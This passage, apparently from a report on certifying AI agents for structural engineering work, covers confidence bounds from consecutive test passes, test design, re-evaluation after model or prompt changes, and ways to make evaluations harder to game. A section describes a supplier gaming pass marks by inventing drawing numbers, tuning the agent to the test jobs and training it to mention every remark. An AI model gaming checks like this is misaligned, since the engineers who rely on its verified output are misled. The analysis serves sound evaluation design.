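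p = 0.05^(1/k)

The formula follows from the probability of passing every run. If an agent passes each run with probability p, it passes k independent runs in a row with probability p^k. The bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. For ten runs, the bound is about 0.74, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Lower bound for the pass probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
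| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

The rows for 29 and 299 correspond to two standards for the strength of aerospace materials. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of the material is stronger than its B-basis value, and at least 99% is stronger than its A-basis value. For their agents, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend three passes during development and at least ten before deployment, with more for critical or more autonomous work. Ten passes are consistent with an agent that fails one run in four, so this recommendation makes sense only if engineers check the output.

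The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the work the agent will do. The ten GKN runs all used the same scenario, so they support a pass probability of at least 0.74 only for that scenario. To support a claim about future jobs, the test needs a variety of jobs chosen at random from the work the office expects.

Repeating the same few jobs many times does not solve this problem. Suppose an office tests 30 random jobs ten times each and gets 300 passes, apparently enough for a bound of 0.99. If the agent always fails on cantilevers, and these make up 5% of the office's work, there is still a 21% chance that the 30 jobs include no cantilevers (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

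The office also has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every failure. If the team runs 14 separate sets of ten trials, an agent with a pass probability of 0.74 will probably pass every trial in at least one set. If the office wants to allow one failure and still claim a pass probability of 0.90, it needs 46 trials instead of 29.

The result applies only to the configuration the office tested. A new model may fail on jobs that the old one handled well, even if it is better on average, so the old model's passes are not evidence about the new one. Changes to the prompts, tools or documentation can also cause new failures, which is why R11 requires a new evaluation after any of them. The office should also use a fixed model version, because the provider might otherwise update the model without the office noticing.

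Pradas-Gómez and colleagues repeat the tests on the same cases after a change, which makes it easy to see what has become worse. But a team that keeps adjusting its prompts until those cases pass will fit the agent to them. Adding new cases in each round would show whether the improvement extends to other jobs. The office should also repeat the reviewer test after changing models, because a new model's mistakes may be different or more confidently worded.

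### Meeting the requirement in form only

A supplier who knows the pass marks may aim for them and lose sight of their purpose. It could fill every source field with an arbitrary drawing number, tune the agent to the test jobs, and train the model to mention every remark in the prompt. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Obaidi and colleagues' tool shows how easily this can happen, since it produced a well-structured requirement for the maths app that nobody could verify. In its 2026 paper, EASA also warns against treating the paper's themes as separate checklists and says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

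The objection is a good reason to design the tests carefully, but not to return to the wording in the opening sentence, "logically coherent and reviewable", because a supplier can satisfy it just by declaring that its system is both.

Some of the tests also make these tricks harder. A made-up drawing number passes the search for blank fields, but an engineer who tries to open the drawing will catch it. A model that mentions every remark fails on the jobs where the remark made no difference. Tuning the agent to the test jobs doesn't help if the office keeps them secret and replaces them regularly. The reviewer test is probably the hardest to cheat, because reviewers have to find real mistakes that neither they nor the supplier have seen before.

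Even that test can lose its value, because reviewers may learn what kinds of error the office tends to plant and stop looking for others. Managers may also give less attention to work that has no pass mark, such as questioning whether a floor needs a beam in that position. The office can reduce the first problem by having someone outside the project choose the errors and by adding a new test case whenever a real mistake gets past the reviewers. The second is harder to solve with another test, so the engineer in responsible charge still has to take part in the design from the start.
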